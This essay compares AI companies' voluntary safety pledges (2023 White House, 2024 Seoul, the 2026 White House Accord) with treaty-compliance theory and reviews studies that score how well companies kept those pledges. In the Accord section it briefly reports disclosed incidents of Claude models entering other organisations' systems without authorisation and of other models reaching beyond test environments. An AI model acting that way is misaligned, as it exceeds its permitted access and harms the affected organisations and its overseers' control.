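# Does the theory of treaty compliance apply to AI companies' safety pledges?

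## What AI companies have promised, and how a pledge differs from a treaty

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Since 2023, they have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, hold back models they cannot make safe and, most recently, hire outside auditors. A pledge is a promise of this kind, made in public without any law requiring it.

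Scholars of international relations have spent decades studying why states keep treaties. No world government can force a state to honour a treaty on arms, trade or pollution, yet states seem to keep most of the treaties they sign. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply so often because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway, an argument called the depth critique. AI companies resemble states in that no authority enforces their pledges as such, but they also answer to rivals, customers, investors, courts and regulators, which states mostly do not.

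In that literature, compliance is behaviour that matches what a promise requires, whether or not the promise caused it. Depth is how far a promise requires its maker to depart from what it would have done without the promise. Suppose a company already pays outsiders to test each model before launch, and then promises to do so. It will comply perfectly, but the promise has zero depth. If it promises to delay a profitable launch whenever the testers find a specified danger, the promise is deeper and the temptation to break it is greater. An observer with access to the facts can check compliance, but depth is harder to establish because it requires guessing what the company would have done otherwise.

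### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) begin with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies committed to red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders, in areas that include biological and cyber risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images.

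Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a literal reading, a company that only catches up with a rival's released model falls outside those commitments. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Several American states have since legislated on parts of the subject, but in October 2026 Congress was still considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Outside researchers have scored the companies on the 2023 commitments, and the scores varied widely.

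### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The next joint pledge included a promise to stop. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: the seven that had made the White House commitments in July 2023, plus IBM and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

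AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, reproduces the text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework would also set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would regard as intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would, "in the extreme", neither develop nor deploy it.

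That is potentially a deep promise, since keeping it could mean giving up a whole generation of products. Its depth in practice depends on who sets the thresholds, and each company sets its own. Its home government and other "trusted actors" may contribute, but the company also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. The signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. They may also withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society.

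The rest of the Seoul text lists eight "current best practices", which match the eight White House commitments almost one for one. All seven original White House signatories also signed in Seoul, so for them this part repeated an existing pledge.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

Some companies had published safety frameworks before they were asked to in Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dates the practice to September 2023 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

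The first versions had specific terms. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It promised not to deploy a model at its third level if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It also promised to pause training of more powerful models if it scaled up faster than its safety procedures allowed. OpenAI graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. After safeguards, a model had to score medium or below to be deployed and high or below to be developed further. Both companies have since revised these terms.

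METR counted twelve companies that had published such a framework by August 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, G42, Cohere and the smaller American developer Magic. By then, four more companies had joined the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments. The frameworks' common features include evaluations for severe risks, information security, deployment safeguards and some arrangement for accountability inside the company. Their legal form is simpler than that of the joint pledges, because one company writes each framework and no other party signs it.

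### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have now signed all three joint pledges. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges but not this one. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did attend the White House meeting, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

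The commitments fit on a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The executives agreed to four "layers of controls and audits" in each company:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
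- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of everyone above.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The clause about hacking followed recent incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, as Infosecurity Magazine noted, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Other parts of the Accord look shallower. AP reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before. For instance, the White House text had included external red-teaming since 2023,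 though auditing a company's whole system of controls is a wider job than red-teaming one model.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no penalties, no certification process and no federal agency to supervise compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories also left open the choice of auditor and the method of testing. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, noted that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how to measure them, in comments reported in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. This vagueness makes compliance hard to study, because an observer cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise without knowing what would count as breaking it.

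The Accord also lacked deadlines (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). Members of the Trump administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set them. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, attended in its place. The White House's statement on the outcome includes two dates (CNA, 2026; Folha de Pernambuco, *EUA*, 2026, in Portuguese).

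By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor. It is also to announce a process for setting up internal controls, with a roadmap and timetable for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the independent board committees are to meet and review compliance with the Accord. The signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers.

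The wording of these milestones varies in strength. The News International described deadlines that the companies must meet. In the White House statement that CNA quoted, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet in time. The auditor deadline covers only hiring one, and neither report gives a date for a finished audit or a penalty for lateness. Still, the dates make part of the Accord checkable in a way that the September text was not, since a company either has an external auditor on 1 January 2027 or does not.

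### Pledge and treaty side by side

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, and its parties must carry it out in good faith. If one party commits a serious breach, the convention gives the others grounds to suspend or end their own obligations. A state that wants to leave normally follows the treaty's exit clause.

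The United States used both rules when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. In February it accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty prohibited, suspended its own obligations and gave the six months' notice that the exit clause required. Its withdrawal took effect in August.

The table compares a treaty of this sort with the pledges above.

| | Treaty between states | AI company's pledge |
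|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The states that will be parties, by negotiation | One company alone (safety frameworks), or several companies with a host government (2023, 2024, 2026) |
| To whom its maker owes it | The other parties, under international law | No one with a legal claim under the pledge itself; companies address the public, customers and governments |
| Who can punish a breach | The other parties, by suspending their own obligations or taking other countermeasures; under some treaties a court or panel can rule on the breach | No one under the pledge itself; customers, investors, courts and regulators may act from outside it |
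| How a party leaves | Through the exit clause, often after months of notice, or with the other parties' consent | By revising or dropping the pledge; the Seoul signatories promised to publish reasons for changes |
| Whether a competitor can take a party's place | Hardly: a state keeps its territory and population whatever it signs | Yes: customers can move to an outsider, a competitor that has not made the pledge |

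The contrast in the third row is partly one of degree. Many treaties also have no penalties, and a state that breaks one may face only complaints. But the other parties to a treaty have a legal claim and a recognised right to withhold their own performance, which nobody has against a company under the Accord. States also make promises to one another without legal force, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 on security and human rights in Europe, and these are much closer to a pledge.

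A treaty is usually also an exchange, in which each side gives something up because the other does. Trump signed the Accord alongside the executives, but only the companies make commitments in its four layers, and each company's commitments hold whether or not the others keep theirs. The Seoul text is structured the same way and contains no provision that a signatory could invoke if a rival broke its commitments.

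As for the last row, companies can disappear as parties in ways that states seldom do. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its obligations under the START I arms treaty by signing a protocol in Lisbon in 1992. The Seoul commitments have no provision for cases where another company buys a signatory or hires away most of its staff. Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Two months later, it was listed as a signatory to the Seoul commitments.

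## Why high compliance between states can mean little

Scholars have two main explanations for why states keep most of their treaties even though penalties are rare. The managerial school, led by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, holds that states generally want to comply, that breaches come mainly from ambiguity, incapacity and changed circumstances, and that help and openness are the best response. The enforcement school, which produced the depth critique, holds that deeper promises are more tempting to break and so need larger penalties.

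### The managerial school

The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all states keep nearly all of their legal obligations nearly all of the time, and other writers have often repeated the line. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, noted that nobody seemed to have supplied evidence for it and doubted that anyone could. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no agreed way to weigh the borders it respected against the ones it crossed. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, described the same difficulty as a missing denominator, because calculating a rate of compliance would require counting the occasions on which a state could have broken an obligation.

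Chayes and Chayes therefore treated the inclination to comply as a working assumption. They thought the rival assumption, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, was equally impossible to prove. They chose theirs because they wanted to know how to improve compliance. Someone who thinks only military and economic interests count can offer little except sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

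They also explained why they found their assumption plausible. Governments cannot keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials follow the existing rule by default, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the others. States also choose which treaties to join, and their negotiations bring out objections early. For example, the American position for the Vienna ozone convention of 1985 needed clearance from the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. Governments would also hardly spend years arguing over wording if they felt free to ignore it.

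Chayes and Chayes thought that states departing from a treaty were seldom cheating deliberately. Often the text is ambiguous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which many observers regarded as a deliberate breach. The treaty stayed in force while the two governments argued about the radar for years, until the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

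Other states lack the means to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its members to report their consumption of them each year. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported in full. Most of the others were developing countries, and an expert group found that they could not collect the data without technical help. Compliance can also take time, because a treaty on pollution or labour standards may require a government to pass laws, hire inspectors and change what thousands of private firms do. A check made too early will therefore find many breaches.

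Even after that, Chayes and Chayes did not expect perfect compliance. American drivers on interstate highways exceed the speed limit by perhaps ten miles an hour on average, and the police mostly leave them alone. A treaty, they argued, likewise needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on what is at stake. The school recommends better procedures for settling disputes, along with money and technical assistance for parties that struggle. Above all, it recommends openness about what each party is doing, since a party that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. It gives little place to retaliation, in which a party stops keeping its own side of the promise, because this burdens the party that retaliates, can start a long exchange of reprisals, and may hurt parties that have complied.

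### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of the managerial school's factual findings but objected to the lesson it drew from them. They explained their objection with a story about school orchestras.

A music teacher complains in print that budget cuts are ruining school music. A sceptical school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing, and counts the mistakes. The orchestras in both districts make very few, so she concludes that rehearsals don't help. But she hasn't considered what they were playing. Her district's orchestras may have adapted to the cuts by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, to avoid embarrassing themselves.

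States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break. The promises they keep are therefore not a fair sample of the promises they could have made. High compliance without penalties might mean that states would keep any treaty without penalties, or that they sign only treaties that need none. Counting breaches cannot show which explanation is right.

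To tell the two possibilities apart, a researcher has to know how difficult the commitments were to keep. Downs and colleagues proposed depth as the measure of a treaty's difficulty.

States can comply with a treaty because it requires little of them. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, reports that for most of the history of the whaling treaties, their quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was almost perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports. The whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. States can also comply by accident. After the Soviet Union broke up, the economies of its successor states collapsed and polluted less, so those states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties without doing anything to implement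 them.

Chayes and Chayes had already noticed that governments may water down a treaty when they doubt that stricter rules would hold. They thought a loose first agreement could lead to a stricter one. The Vienna ozone convention of 1985 contained no substantive obligations, but two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption entirely by the same date. The schools agree that states often start with easy promises, but disagree about whether help and openness will be enough to secure compliance once the promises become hard.

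### A model of two tariffs

Downs and colleagues used a simple model of trade to show why promises that are hard to keep might need penalties. Two states each charge a tariff of 100 percent on the other's goods. Both would be better off if both tariffs came down, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does, because protecting domestic industries wins its government political support. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

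The states then agree to cut their tariffs by the same amount. In any period, either can cheat by raising its tariff again while the other's is still low. The victim can retaliate in the next period by raising its own tariff and keeping it high for a set number of periods before cooperation resumes. A state tempted to cheat has to compare its gain now with its losses later.

How a party weighs the immediate gain from cheating against the later loss from punishment depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to the next period relative to this one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. Losing the treaty's benefits for the next period is then equivalent to losing 0.95 of a period's benefits today. Two periods of punishment are equivalent to losing 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 periods' benefits today. For endless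 punishment, the sum is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on, which adds up to 19 periods' benefits.

In one example of a tariff treaty between two states, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. The punishment needed rises steeply as the cuts get deeper. If the victim responds to any breach by abandoning the treaty forever, the deepest cut the two states can sustain is 37.19 percent. They might both prefer a 50 percent cut, but each would know that the other would gain by cheating on it, even if they never cooperated again.

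The ceiling exists because, as tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to reverse them grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Each government originally set its tariff at the level that suited it best, so a small cut does it almost no harm, just as a step from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. Its exporters gain immediately from the partner's small cut. But each further point cut from the tariff hurts the government more than the one before, so it would gain more by reversing all its cuts.

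An appendix to the article gives an approximate formula for how each state values the two tariffs. For an equal cut of r percentage points on both sides, it simplifies to two expressions, in which k, g and m are constants that reflect the states' preferences:

- the one-period gain from cheating is k × r²
- the one-period benefit of the treaty is g × r − m × r²

With numbers like those in the example, doubling the cut quadruples the temptation but less than doubles the benefit. Going from a 5 percent cut to a 37.19 percent cut multiplies the temptation by about 55, while the benefit grows only a few times over. If S is the value of the punishment in periods (1.85 for two periods, 19 for endless ones), the treaty holds as long as k × r² is no greater than S × (g × r − m × r²). Solving for r gives the deepest treaty that the punishment can protect:

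r = S × g / (k + S × m)

A larger S always permits a deeper treaty, but each increase helps less than the last. The figures of 5 and 37.19 percent depend on the constants that Downs and colleagues chose and are not estimates of any real tariff. The general result depends much less on those constants. Deeper agreements need larger penalties, and beyond some depth the parties cannot impose a large enough penalty on each other.

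The penalty must be at least as large as the cheating state's gain. It need not match the harm to the victim, and Downs and colleagues said bluntly that fairness must come second to deterrence. The penalty can also take a different form from the breach. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) lists fines, a withheld loan, stalled talks on another subject and the loss of a good reputation as possibilities.

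He also explains why the rarity of punishment between states proves little. States never have to use a penalty that deters every breach, so a long record without punishment could mean that penalties are irrelevant or that they work perfectly. Similarly, states may settle most disputes by negotiation because negotiation works, or because both sides know what follows if it fails.

### The evidence from treaties

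If the managerial school is right, many treaties without penalties should have made states change course substantially, whereas if the enforcement school is right, most of these treaties should be shallow, and states should cheat on the deep ones.

Downs and colleagues began with nuclear arms control, where the limits closely followed what each side had planned to build. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was building no new ones, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. Both could add submarine missiles and improve the weapons they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons, counting multiple warheads and cruise missiles.

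The Montreal Protocol, the managerial school's favourite example of a treaty that became stricter, has also been found shallow. Most of the reduction in CFC emissions came before ratification, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the protocol wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make voluntarily. By then, as Downs pointed out in 1998, the big American producers had developed substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for a ban. Murdoch and Sandler's finding concerns the original protocol, so it does not settle how deep the full phase-out of 1990 was.

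Trade is a better test because the same states made progressively deeper agreements over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the GATT authorised sanctions only once in its history. The agreements that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 both removed more trade barriers and strengthened the penalties. A ruling now takes effect unless every member votes to reject it, and the winner can retaliate if the loser neither changes its policy nor offers compensation. Downs and colleagues read the negotiating record as showing that the states would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger penalties. They also doubted that the old system had been as lenient as it looked, because between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation, on its own authority,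 in half of the cases it took to the GATT.

The managerial school's best case may be the rules on oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international treaty limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but they discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments switched to regulating equipment, requiring tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water so that crews would no longer fill empty oil tanks with seawater and then pump out the mixture. The new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school credits transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has a tank. Downs and colleagues agreed that transparency was critical but noted that the penalties had changed too. A port could now turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about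 $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Because visibility and penalties improved together, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

Selection should distort evidence from breaches less than evidence from compliance. Shallow treaties produce few breaches, so those that occur should come disproportionately from treaties that members were tempted to break. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they considered both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. Neither ambiguity nor incapacity can easily explain a gap that large. These cases show that some states cheat on purpose, but Downs and colleagues say they selected them as counterexamples, so they can't show how many states do.

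Downs later argued that noncompliance may be calculated even when the managerial school's innocent explanations seem to fit. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they could not agree, and a later dispute over its meaning is then a real disagreement that further talks will not clear up. A government's lack of capacity can also be partly a choice, since it decides how many inspectors to pay for.

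The most systematic evidence also comes from Downs's 1998 article, in which he and two colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements among several states, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify. The other ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement on depth and on enforcement, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

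That is a strong relationship, but it rests on a small and particular sample, and Downs called the measure of depth crude. The researchers scored depth by how much behaviour had changed since the parties created the agreement, not by how much the agreement demanded. Their measure therefore counts changes that would have happened without the agreement, which is the error described in the depth critique. Only ten of the fifty agreements had clear penalties, so a few doubtful scores among them could change the correlation considerably. The correlation shows that states tend to attach penalties to their deeper agreements, which supports the view that negotiators think penalties are necessary. Testing whether the negotiators are right would require comparing deep agreements with and without penalties that were otherwise alike, and Downs acknowledged that there were too few to do this.

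### Whether smaller groups can go deeper

If penalties limit depth, states could look for partners that need fewer of them. Downs and colleagues suggested admitting only states that will seldom have reason to defect. The members would lose whatever the excluded states might have contributed, but they could set stricter rules and agree to enforce them. This might explain why many deeply cooperative arrangements have few members, while large ones tend to be shallow. Downs and colleagues left open whether governments have to choose between broad membership and deep cooperation.

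In 1998 Downs took the idea further and proposed that a small, strict group could admit others later, as the early European Community did. France and Germany went ahead with their neighbours in the 1950s without Britain, which would have joined only something much weaker. From the same fifty environmental agreements, Downs and his colleagues picked out seven that began small with strong enforcement and fourteen that began with broad membership, soft commitments and no coercion. The typical small agreement achieved significantly more cooperation, even after they allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of the broad ones seemed to have achieved nothing. The seven small agreements also grew, by an average of 308 percent.

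Seven agreements is a small sample, though, and percentage growth can look large when a group starts small. A group of five states that admits fifteen more has grown by 300 percent. Downs added that the method suits only problems where members gain a lot from cooperating with each other while other states stay outside.

### Objections to the depth critique

The depth of a treaty, like that of a company's pledge, is hard to establish because no one can observe what the parties would have done without it. Downs and colleagues proposed estimating this from the situation at the time of signing or the trend in the years before it, and admitted that both measures were quite crude.

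The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War show how much a treaty's apparent depth depends on the estimate of what states would have done without it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START I, from 1991, cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues were inclined to accept them as deep agreements that had needed little enforcement, but hesitated because the Soviet political system that had set the earlier trend no longer existed. They wrote that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its behaviour afterwards. This is a fair point, but defenders of the depth critique could make a similar one about almost any deep treaty that holds without penalties. They could say that it was shallower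 than it looked, and their opponents would have no better estimate with which to reply.

They also thought that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still preferred to study enforcement because governments know something about designing penalties but very little about changing what other governments want. They accepted that their argument would fail if situations like the prisoner's dilemma turned out to be much rarer in international regulation than game theorists suppose. Some agreements give states no temptation to break them. Once states have settled on common rules for bank transfers, for example, none gains by using different ones.

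Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) raised a related problem about which states choose to sign, whereas the depth critique is mostly about which terms they choose. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which a state promises not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that states that accepted the article imposed fewer restrictions afterwards. Von Stein argued that these states already differed from the others in ways that made them likely to comply, and that researchers cannot measure some of these differences directly. When her statistical model took account of this, the legal commitment itself seemed to have little power to constrain. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, comparing signatories with otherwise similar states that had not signed, and still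 found an effect.

The exchange did not settle whether a treaty constrains its members or only screens them. If it only screens them, signing reveals which states would have behaved as the treaty requires anyway. This is useful, for instance, to an investor who wants to know which governments will not restrict payments. But a treaty that only screens can have an excellent compliance record without changing any state's behaviour, even if its terms would have been demanding for the states that stayed out.

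The tariff model assumes that two states already have a treaty to enforce, but they must first agree on one, and the many possible treaties suit them differently. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore modelled cooperation as bargaining followed by enforcement. A high δ helps enforcement, because future losses weigh more heavily on a state tempted to cheat. But it can hinder bargaining, because states that expect to live with an agreement for a long time care more about its terms and have a stronger incentive to hold out for a better deal. So patient states could enforce a deep treaty but may take years to conclude one. This gives a second explanation for shallow or missing treaties, unrelated to weak penalties.

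Lisa Martin went furthest in "Against Compliance", a 2013 chapter. She argued that compliance is a legal concept that political scientists have mistaken for a measure of a treaty's effect. They want to know how states would have behaved without the agreement, and a count of kept and broken rules, however careful, doesn't answer that. Suppose that a state promises to cut its tariff from 100 to 50 percent and stops at 60. It is in breach, yet its policy has changed far more than that of a state that promised a cut to 95 percent and made it. Raustiala similarly distinguishes compliance from effectiveness, the degree to which a rule brings about the intended change. These arguments support the depth critique's warning about high compliance, and they also imply that low compliance alone can't show that a treaty has failed.

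### What the argument assumes

Downs and colleagues modeled states and left several features of states implicit. Their conclusions depend heavily on four of these features.

- The parties last. Retaliation deters a cheat by taking away future benefits, so it has no hold on a party that does not expect to be there, or that cares little about later periods. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.95, even endless punishment would be worth only one period of lost benefits, not 19.
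- The parties know each other. The model contains two states and nobody else. Each knows who has promised what, roughly how much the other gains from cheating, and whether it has cheated. When breaches are hard to see, states may retaliate against violations that never happened. Downs's answer is to demand more evidence before retaliating and then to punish more severely.
- The parties can retaliate. Each benefits from the other's restraint and can take its own away. This is easiest with tariffs, which a state can raise against one partner alone. It is harder with pollution, because a state that pollutes more in reply also harms those that kept their word, and because the incentive to punish a violator falls as the number of members grows.
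- The parties bargain over the terms. Each accepts limits on itself in return for limits on the others, and the negotiators know roughly what they will be able to enforce. If they expect weak penalties, they write a shallow treaty.

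## How well AI companies have kept their pledges, and why they miss

The depth critique explains why states so often comply with treaties that nobody enforces. It applies to AI companies only if they also comply often, and on the public evidence they don't. Companies have shown that they did roughly half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Of the twenty that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, eight had apparently not done so by September 2026.

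### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments, including the fifteen that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. One indicator is whether a company's bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report flaws) covers its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

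The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The averages for the eight commitments differed just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies earned the points because they make no audio or image models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
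| Report capabilities, limits and risks publicly | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 55% | The wording is loose and the researchers gave credit generously |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Seven showed that their own staff did it; only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
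| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 23 percent for model weights. The figures differ because in one place they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero, and in another they give it full marks.

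The method's main limit is that it counts undisclosed acts as not performed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how. But secrecy can explain only part of the low scores. Protecting weights accounts for three of the 30 indicators, so if every company were secretly meeting all three, the average would rise to about 61 percent. Full marks for information sharing, much of which is confidential by nature, would raise it to about 67 percent. Secrecy is also unlikely to explain the low score for bug bounties, because a company gains little from offering a reward that outsiders don't know about.

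Other choices by the researchers raised the scores. They gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the researchers noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies scored best where they had their own reasons to act. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since these reports also advertise the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September signatories averaged 45. Both groups of signatories had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues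 suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. This resembles von Stein's argument about the International Monetary Fund that signing may show which parties would have behaved well anyway.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. Ten had not publicly met every part of the promise, though a company could be among them even if it had published something. Six of the sixteen received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

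Later counts cover twenty companies, because Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes twelve signatories with a published framework. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment.

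The number of signatories without a published framework has hardly changed. METR counted nine in March 2025 and eight by December, after Nvidia published its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), which set out to collect every public version of these frameworks, again found twelve developers that had published one in September 2026. Zhu counted developers rather than signatories, but the companies he names are all on METR's list, so the same eight are probably still missing. At least two of them had not caught up by the summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, urged both Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

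### What the published frameworks promise

The twelve companies that published frameworks kept this part of their promise, but a framework can contain very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. No company scored as much as 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

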